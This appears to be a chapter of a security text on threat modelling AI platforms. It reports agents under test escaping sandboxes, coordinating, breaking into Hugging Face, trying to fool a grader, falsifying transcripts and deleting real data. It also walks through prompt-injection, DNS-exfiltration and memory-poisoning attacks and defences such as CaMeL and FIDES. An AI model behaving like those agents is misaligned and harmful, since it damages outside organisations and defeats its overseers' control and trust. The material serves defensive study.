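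## The workload as attacker: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hosting companies expect some customers to run hostile code, but in July 2026 an attack came from a platform operator's own workload. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The incident tests the seventh assumption, that the program has no aims and does not look for ways around its limits.

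### From a hacking test to a break-in

OpenAI runs these tests to learn what an attacker could do with its models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

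OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

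| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the shared service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI fixes the flaws it knows about, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents in the new runs set up a message board and get back online |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
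| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its internal systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and announces it |

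An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't know what it meant.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR estimates that 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and the attack might have gone further if they hadn't.

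The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases, code and cloud accounts. They read data from five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or published software.

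The boundaries between agents, between the sandboxes and the internet, and between the test environment and the rest of OpenAI's research network all failed. At Hugging Face, the boundary between uploaded files and the servers that process them also failed, because a malicious dataset could run code on those servers. The sixth assumption failed again here, this time with a dataset instead of a model file.

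### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded otherwise after studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check *how* they got each flag. They looked on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

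OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. A few refused. One agent stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the other agent's message as permission. If an outsider had written the message, it would have been a prompt injection.

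METR's account of the motive is well supported but not certain. The researchers couldn't read so many long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the questions it agreed with METR did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

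### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in that review. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

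- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
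- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged that the first three cases it found were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that judgment, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the conduct to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

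The change of view rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

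Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents. Its models already had internet access, so they didn't have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get online. Testing for internet access before each run would have caught Anthropic's mistake. OpenAI needs an environment that keeps agents contained even when one shared service fails, and says it is building controls for that.

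### The model as an adversary

In the cases described so far, the cause of an agent's harmful action might be planted text, a mistake about where it is, a badly chosen objective, or a message from another agent. The affected organisation sees the same intrusion whatever the cause. Anthropic changed its diagnosis within weeks, but isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the incidents whichever diagnosis was correct.

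A threat model can therefore list the model among the possible adversaries without settling the cause of its behaviour. The cause matters to the people who train the model and to anyone estimating how often it will misbehave, but it matters little to an engineer deciding whether a sandbox should be able to reach the production network.

A model acting as an attacker starts inside the platform, with whatever credentials its task requires, and can work for days. Its objective can be trivial. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a scoring check that didn't exist, so a security team could be wrong to dismiss an attack just because nobody would profit from it.

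Running many agents at once also makes it more likely that one will get through a boundary, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past a filter. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a particular hole, 10,000 independent agents still have about a 63% chance of finding it. If they share a message board, one discovery is enough for all of them. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A platform therefore has to isolate agents from one another even when they belong to the same customer, much as it isolates tenants. Otherwise, the limits on a single agent are a poor guide to what the whole group can do.

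### Configuration failures or capable agents

There is a good case for blaming the unusual tests. Both companies had told the models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI had also set impossible tasks with budgets large enough for agents to run for days. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and runtime, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as 100-fold or more. It also found that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered the original tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

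This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and just repaired the flaws it knew about, yet agents were online again within about a day of the restart. A configuration checklist can't cover a flaw nobody has discovered. Misconfiguration also can't explain a case mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

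Configuration mistakes are also common. AWS and OpenAI ran sandboxes with name lookups left on. Anthropic's test environments had an open connection as early as January, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed it until July. The models found the connection because they were looking for a way to finish their tasks.

Better training makes harmful actions less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The figures still support planning for agents that find configuration failures whenever a task gives them a reason to look. Neither company has shown how often ordinary tasks give agents such a reason.

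### Harm to outsiders and California's lawsuit

The main victims of these incidents were organisations that had no part in the tests, whereas a consumer app's threat model mostly concerns harm to its users and its maker. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. It also had trouble investigating, because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked analysis of the attack logs. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

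A threat model for an AI platform should include outside systems among the things to protect. It should record who watches outgoing activity, who can stop a run, and how an outsider can trace an attack to the platform and report it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so an operator can't count on victims to raise the alarm. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

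Courts are now being asked to decide who pays for such harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. The state argues that outsiders shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

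The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says in its published account that its own alert on 19 July revealed this.

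California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes misalignment seriously and has published detailed reports. The company also objected that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosures support that objection, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings.

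A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. If something similar happens again, it will probably be harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, because OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and published a detailed account of what its agents did.

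## Published threat models and a worked example

Two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security company NCC Group published Models-As-Threat-Actors, a method that treats the model as an adversary. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes the model as an asset that someone might steal, a control when a company relies on its judgement, and a threat actor. Designers should deny a model anything they would deny an attacker, especially if it handles untrusted data.

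In one of nccdavid's examples, a model decides when to shut down a factory because conditions have become life-threatening. Treating the model as a threat actor means keeping it but adding fixed checks for conditions known to be dangerous, so that production stops even if the model misses them.

The method can also reveal attacks that are easy to overlook. Suppose an application shows users only whether the model found their joke funny or unfunny. An attacker can submit a "joke" that tells the model to answer "funny" if the first letter of its hidden instructions falls between A and M. Five such questions are enough to identify any of the 26 letters, because 2⁵ = 32, so a 20-letter password takes at most 100 questions. If the model answers some of them wrongly, the attacker would have to repeat them.

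### How the main frameworks sort threats

Other organisations have published broader frameworks. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* introduces more than 300 pages of advice from over 170 experts. OWASP also publishes a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Google's Secure AI Framework comes with an introduction for engineers, the *Secure AI Development Primer*. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

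The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to AI. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) extends the six categories in STRIDE with a seventh for attacks on agents.

| Framework | How it sorts threats | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | By route: the model's input, the development process, or a conventional attack on the running system | Fuller coverage of multi-agent systems, which was on its roadmap for 2026 |
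| OWASP's agentic top ten | Ten headline risks, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents | Everything outside the ten |
| Google's primer | By part of the system: data, infrastructure, application | Access control, network security and other ordinary measures |
| MITRE ATLAS | By the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to final damage | Weaknesses that no known attack has used |
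| NIST's overlays | By protective control, with the attacks each one addresses | Generative AI and agents, so far |
| NCC Group's method | By what an attacker can do to or through the model | Familiar weaknesses in ordinary software |
| ASTRIDE | By effect, as in STRIDE, plus one category for attacks on agents | A rule for attacks that fit two categories |

Google's primer deliberately omits ordinary security measures because it calls them essential and assumes that the reader has them. But Lilli's open endpoints, the name lookups in ChatGPT's sandbox and the unpatched drivers at AI cloud companies were all failures of ordinary measures, and a team that relied on the primer alone could have missed all of these. The primer is more useful on model files, where it warns that an attacker could hide operations that read credentials and send them over the network.

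The AI Exchange describes top-ten lists as a way to raise awareness. It says that OWASP's list for language models is intentionally incomplete and omits, for example, prompt security. An engineer checking Lilli against that list might therefore have missed that an intruder could rewrite its prompts.

ASTRIDE's new category fits awkwardly with the six from STRIDE, which sort threats by what happens to the system, such as tampering or information disclosure. The new category covers causes, such as prompt injection. EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, therefore belongs under both information disclosure and the new category. An engineer can record it twice without much harm, but a count of threats per category would mean little.

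### NIST's unfinished overlays

An overlay adapts controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, two of them for agents. The project got this name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

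The latest overlay text is a January outline (NIST, 2026) that covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It had intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by mid-2026, but in late October the project page still had only the outline.

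The outline treats threat modelling as a separate control. The overlays assume an organisation has already implemented NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, but that baseline doesn't include this control, so an organisation could meet the baseline without having made a threat model.

The outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That can work for a program that expects sensor readings, but it would be poor advice for a language model. A language model has no separate syntax for commands, as David C pointed out, so a filter has nothing definite to look for.

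### Who has to follow them, and whether they work

None of these frameworks is by itself binding on private companies. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, but the overlays are only guidelines for how to apply it.

Some of this advice could still become mandatory. The AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard for the EU AI Act. The Act is binding. Companies can choose whether to use such a standard, but following one that the EU has formally recognised makes it easier to show compliance. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. Suppliers would presumably have to meet its requirements to win contracts.

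There is very little evidence that any of these frameworks helps people find more flaws. The AI Exchange quotes praise from security managers at Dutch Railways, Peloton and Lenovo, which shows that practitioners value it. NCC Group's method came with attack scenarios but no measurements.

To evaluate their approach, Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 labelled diagrams of invented systems and trained image-reading models on two-thirds of them. On one example diagram, a model found one threat before training and three afterwards. Their claim of significantly better accuracy needs stronger evidence, because they don't report what share of the threats the models found or compare the models with human engineers. At some points in training, the model's error was also three times as high on diagrams it hadn't trained on as on those it had, which suggests that it was partly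 memorising.

A convincing test would give two groups of engineers the same system with known flaws, let only one group use the framework, and count the flaws each group found.

### Lists of attacks and lists of mechanisms

Engineers can use a list of attacks to consider what someone might do to the system, or a list of protective mechanisms to check whether the system has each one, even if nobody has ever attacked it.

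Li and colleagues use the missing trusted clock to argue for lists of mechanisms. Without such a clock, a tool can give an agent a false time. Existing taxonomies of agent security sort threats by attack method, target or trust relationship. None had a category for time, because nobody attacks the time in a chatbot. The researchers noticed that the clock was missing only by going through the textbook list of mechanisms.

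Li and colleagues also worry about the order of events in an agent's records. Investigators need that order to work out what caused what. In the tests, transcript timestamps followed the real system clock, so to change the recorded order, an attacker would have to make the agent rewrite its transcript.

The argument is sound, though a list of attacks could still include the clock. Hardly anyone puts the clock on the diagram, but an engineer who did would find the threat of a forged date, which is tampering under STRIDE.

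Lists of mechanisms also have gaps. Operating-system textbooks don't cover a clerk who approves requests without reading them, and Li and colleagues left the model out of their map. Finding 65 missing mechanisms also doesn't show which to add first. The obvious way to set priorities is to find out which attacks people actually carry out.

NIST's overlays combine the two approaches, starting with attacks. To build an overlay, NIST takes each attack in its taxonomy and looks for controls that address it in SP 800-53, which is a list of mechanisms. A mechanism that addresses no listed attack can therefore be left out. SP 800-53 includes controls for time stamps and clock synchronisation, but neither is named in the January outline, although NIST states that the selection is incomplete.

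*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new NIST draft, revises the taxonomy. It sorts attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

### An invented company and its assistant

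The example below is invented. Brightwater imports kitchen equipment, has 200 staff, and rents an AI assistant from a hosting provider. Staff use it through a phone app or a web page.

- The assistant reads staff email and drafts replies and payments, but a person has to approve each one before it goes out.
- It writes and runs Python in a code sandbox. The sandbox can't open outside connections, but it can look up internet names.
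- It has one third-party skill, invoice-match, which compares suppliers' invoices with a directory of bank details on the publisher's server.
- It runs on machines shared with another customer, a market-research firm. Each customer has its own containers, but they all use the same kernel.

Brightwater first needs to know which security tasks are its own and which are the provider's. According to the AI Exchange, a company that uses a hosted model still has to secure its own prompts, identities, tool permissions and monitoring, while the provider runs the model and its servers. Brightwater can change what the skill is allowed to read but not how the containers are separated, which only the provider can change.

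**Assets.** The most valuable asset is the email, partly because other services send password-reset links to the mailbox. Anyone who can read it can take over accounts that the assistant has no connection to. The key that the agent runtime uses to fetch mail is just as valuable. Brightwater also needs to prevent unauthorised changes to suppliers' account numbers and to the assistant's instructions, saved notes and logs. The market-research firm's data belongs on the list too, because Brightwater's assistant could damage it.

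**Entry points and trust boundaries.** Each entry point below leads across at least one boundary.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows a staff address | From outside into the model's input |
| The skill's instructions | Its publisher, with every update | From the publisher into the model's input |
| The supplier directory | Whoever controls the publisher's server, at any time | From that server into the model's input |
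| Output from the sandbox | Any program the model has run | From the sandbox into the model's input |
| Saved notes | The assistant, in earlier sessions | From one session into the next |
| The shared machine | The other customer's programs | From the neighbour's containers into Brightwater's |
| The phone app | Whoever holds an unlocked phone | From the phone into the application code |

Data and requests also cross boundaries on the way out. The model's output goes to the runtime, the sandbox sends name lookups to a resolver, and drafts go to a person for approval.

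The most likely adversary is a fraudster with an email account. Others are the skill's publisher, someone who has broken into the publisher's server, a criminal using the neighbour's account, a dishonest employee at the provider, a Brightwater employee who wants to read colleagues' mail, and the model itself. Rescorla's list of mutually suspicious parties also includes the sources of the model's training data.

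**Assumptions.** Brightwater writes down how it would discover that each one is false:

1. The mail server gives each employee access only to their own mail. Brightwater can test this by asking the assistant for a colleague's messages.
2. The provider installs security updates promptly. Brightwater can't check this, so it asks for evidence and puts a deadline in the contract.
3. The assistant can't alter its own logs. Brightwater can ask it to try.
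4. The date comes from the runtime's clock, and no email or skill can change it. This matters for payment deadlines, and it is on the list only because someone went through a list of mechanisms.
5. Nobody tampered with the model during training. Brightwater has no practical way to check and accepts the risk.

The model's obedience isn't on the list. Brightwater plans on the basis that the model may follow any text it reads.

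### Three attack paths

**The reset link.** A fraudster asks Brightwater's accounting service to reset a clerk's password, and the service emails her a link. The fraudster also sends her an email with hidden text. When she asks the assistant to summarise her morning's mail, it reads both emails. The hidden text contains instructions, presented as a routine "link check", to run a short Python program on any link from the accounting service. The program does a DNS lookup for a name that contains the link, under a domain the fraudster owns.

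A 100-character link fits in a single lookup, so a monitor that checks for unusual traffic volumes won't detect it. The fraudster then opens the link before the clerk does.

This attack moves from the email to the model, then to the sandbox, and then to the network. The assistant has permission for every step. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary access control checks one request at a time, so it can't detect a series of permitted actions that add up to theft. Requiring a person to approve outgoing mail doesn't help either, because the attack sends no mail. A DNS resolver that refuses lookups for unapproved names blocks this path.

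Someone who controls the skill publisher's server changes one supplier's account number in the supplier directory. A genuine invoice then arrives with the correct number. The skill reports a mismatch, and the assistant drafts a payment to the altered number, with a note saying it has corrected an error in the invoice. A clerk approves the payment, believing the assistant caught a mistake.

The attack crosses from a third-party tool into the model and then into the application code that prepares payments. Brightwater's copy of the skill never changes, so scanning it again finds nothing. The directory contains a false account number but no instructions, so there is no prompt injection to detect. The payment software can stop the attack by comparing each account number with Brightwater's own records and holding any change until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number.

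**Attack from a neighbouring container.** A criminal steals a login from the market-research firm and runs a program in one of the firm's containers. The program exploits a known flaw in a graphics driver's helper software, which the provider hasn't updated, and gains administrator rights on the shared machine. There it finds the key that Brightwater's runtime uses to fetch mail, and the criminal uses the key to download all 200 mailboxes directly from the mail server.

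This attack crosses from the infrastructure into the application code without involving Brightwater's model, so it leaves no trace in the assistant's transcripts. Putting each customer in a separate virtual machine blocks the attack, because administrator rights in the neighbour's machine would no longer give access to Brightwater's key. This separation also protects the neighbour from programs that Brightwater's assistant runs.

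### Ranking the three paths

Multiplying the yearly chance of an attack by the damage gives an expected loss. These figures are as invented as the company.

| Path | Chance per year | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset link | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Supplier directory | 8% | $200,000 | $16,000 |
| Break-in from next door | 0.5% | $3 million | $15,000 |

The reset link attack has the highest estimated likelihood because anyone can send an email, rehearse the attack on a rented copy of the assistant, and try it on many companies. The model will probably resist most attempts, which lowers the estimate. The damage depends on what the stolen account can do.

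For the supplier directory, the attacker has to control one particular server. That rules out most criminals, although a dishonest publisher would already control it. The damage is lower because the real supplier will complain about the missing money, probably after one or two payments.

An attack from another account on the same machine requires a stolen account, an unpatched machine and a worthwhile victim who happens to share it. This attack does by far the most damage because the attacker gets everyone's mail at once.

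The order of the last two could easily change. If the chance of a break-in were 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss from one would be $30,000, well above the supplier directory's, and at anything over about 1.7% it would rank first. Brightwater has no way to tell which of these percentages is right. Expected loss also doesn't reflect that a $3 million loss might close the company, while a $200,000 loss probably wouldn't.

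Brightwater can adopt two of the controls without settling the ranking. Comparing account numbers is a small change to its own software, and restricting name lookups should be a modest request to the provider. Separate virtual machines may require a more expensive contract or a different provider, so the better estimate is worth getting before making that decision.

### What a phone-app checklist would have found

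OWASP's checklist for mobile apps would have missed all three paths. It requires an app to clean untrusted input, but the fraudster's hidden text is ordinary English with no forbidden characters. Identity pinning confirms that the app has reached the expected server, but the false account number comes from that server. The rule against components with known vulnerabilities is the most relevant, because the break-in from next door depends on one. But the checklist covers the app's components, and the outdated driver software is on the provider's machine.

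The checklist has no entries for a sandbox that runs new code or for another tenant on the same machine. Among the AI frameworks, NCC Group's list would not have covered the break-in either, because conventional attacks are outside its scope. The AI Exchange has a part on conventional attacks against running systems, so it is the better starting point for Brightwater.

The phone checklist would still have found real problems. Suppose the app stores a clerk's login unencrypted and never requires her to sign in again. Someone who steals her unlocked phone can then open the app and ask the assistant for the reset link. The checklist's rules on storage and authentication cover this attack, which is easier to carry out than any of the three above.

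## Enforcing security outside the model

Brightwater assumes that its assistant's model may follow instructions in any text it reads, so its controls cannot depend on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May 2026, states the general rule that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the security policy wherever the agent acts, such as when it opens a file, runs a command, contacts another machine or saves something for later.

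These checks work the same way whatever makes the model misbehave, but they stop only what the policy forbids, and they don't make the model truthful or competent. They also depend on the trusted computing base, which here includes the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The model may attack these parts, so they must withstand hostile requests, just as a kernel must withstand any system call from a malicious program.

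### Five principles and eleven attacks

The paper takes five principles from older security research. One is *least privilege*. Two others match Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor: *tamper resistance*, which the paper applies to the whole trusted computing base, and *complete mediation*, which means that no request bypasses the monitor. Under *secure information flow*, the policy controls where data may go, even after an agent has legitimately read it. Under *human weak link*, the design accounts for users who misread a prompt, administrators who set a loose policy and developers who leave bugs in the monitor.

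The paper then applies these principles to eleven real attacks. All eleven violate secure information flow, so the last column lists only the other principles that each attack violates, according to the paper's table.

| Target or attack | What happened | Also violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message made it hide private emails in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (open ports) | A web page made this coding agent put its file system online | Least privilege |
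| ChatGPT (SpAIware) | A document or website planted false memories | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent edited its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page led it to paste personal data into an attacker's site | Human weak link |
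| Devin (secrets) | A web page made it send out stored keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket made it leak credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A name lookup carried secrets out | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to paste a hostile command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

SpAIware shows how several failures combine. ChatGPT's Mac app could save facts about a user as "memories" and load them into later conversations. When ChatGPT read a hostile document or website, hidden text made it save the attacker's instructions as a memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server in the URL of an invisible image.

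Tamper resistance failed when a stranger's text entered ChatGPT's memories, which it treated as the user's own preferences. Least privilege failed because the app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. Information flow control failed because no rule stopped the app from sending conversations to an unknown server. Restricting which servers the app could contact would have stopped the theft, and checking new memories would have confined the attack to one conversation.

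The classification is loose. The paper's table omits least privilege for SpAIware and two principles for Cursor, although the text includes them. The sample is also narrow, because Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, one of the paper's researchers, reported ten of the eleven attacks. These cases show that old principles can explain new attacks, but not how often each principle fails.

### Permissions for issue 745

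Least privilege requires someone to know what the task needs. An Android developer chooses an app's permissions once, for a fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues use two requests about GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs, to show why this doesn't work for an agent.

The user first asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open the issue's page and write in its comment box, and it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks it to summarise the issue, which requires reading the page but not writing anything.

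The runtime could clear the model's input and work out new permissions from the second request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the runtime keeps the input, text from the issue page could influence the choice of permissions. The narrowest policy can also block useful work, since a good summary may need to cover a linked issue the user never mentioned.

Where the check happens also matters. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks gives little control over what those clicks do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the browser sends. For example, posting a comment on GitLab produces a recognisable request however the agent moves the mouse.

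### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the user wants to message Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. In simplified form, the plan is:

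```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes this program. It never sees the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It labels the messages with their source and with who may read them.
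3. The *quarantined* model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools. The interpreter records that the address came from the channel.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the call and its labels to a policy, a short function that allows or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker has posted an instruction in the channel to send out the company's files. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a value. The program has no line that sends files, and the attacker's text can't add one.

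The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The program then runs exactly as written and sends the message to the attacker. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would stop this, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to supply the address or approve an exception.

### FIDES hides untrusted text as it goes

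*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach developed by Microsoft researchers. The model chooses one tool at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but the runtime stores each untrusted result and shows the model only a variable name in its place.

Each piece of data carries two labels, for whether it is trusted and for who may read it. Combining data combines the labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both:

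{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Before each tool call, the runtime can check that any action with consequences is based only on trusted data and that outgoing information goes only to people allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't settle every step in advance, because the next action depends on what the emails contain. FIDES has a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no, and the main model sees that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the runtime passes these to the calendar without showing them to the main model.

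The yes-or-no answer came from untrusted email, so the policy has to make an exception for it. A hostile email can still cause a meeting to be created and determine who is invited, even though the exception seems reasonable because one bit can't hold an instruction.

### What the checks stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

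The researchers counted zero policy violations after rereading the cases the benchmark had scored as successful attacks. Some were scoring errors. In others, the attack met the benchmark's criteria for success through an action the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The researchers also labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

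The cost was large. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic agent | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| **Average** | **84.3%** | **41.9%** | **50.0%** |

Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks, but FIDES still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. A better model helped, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. Some of the other failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The tested version also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, so the results don't measure how well that restriction works.

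*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents work together. In the experiment, three agents each had their own copy of CaMeL. A coordinator had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a messaging agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. A hostile record in the database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside email address.

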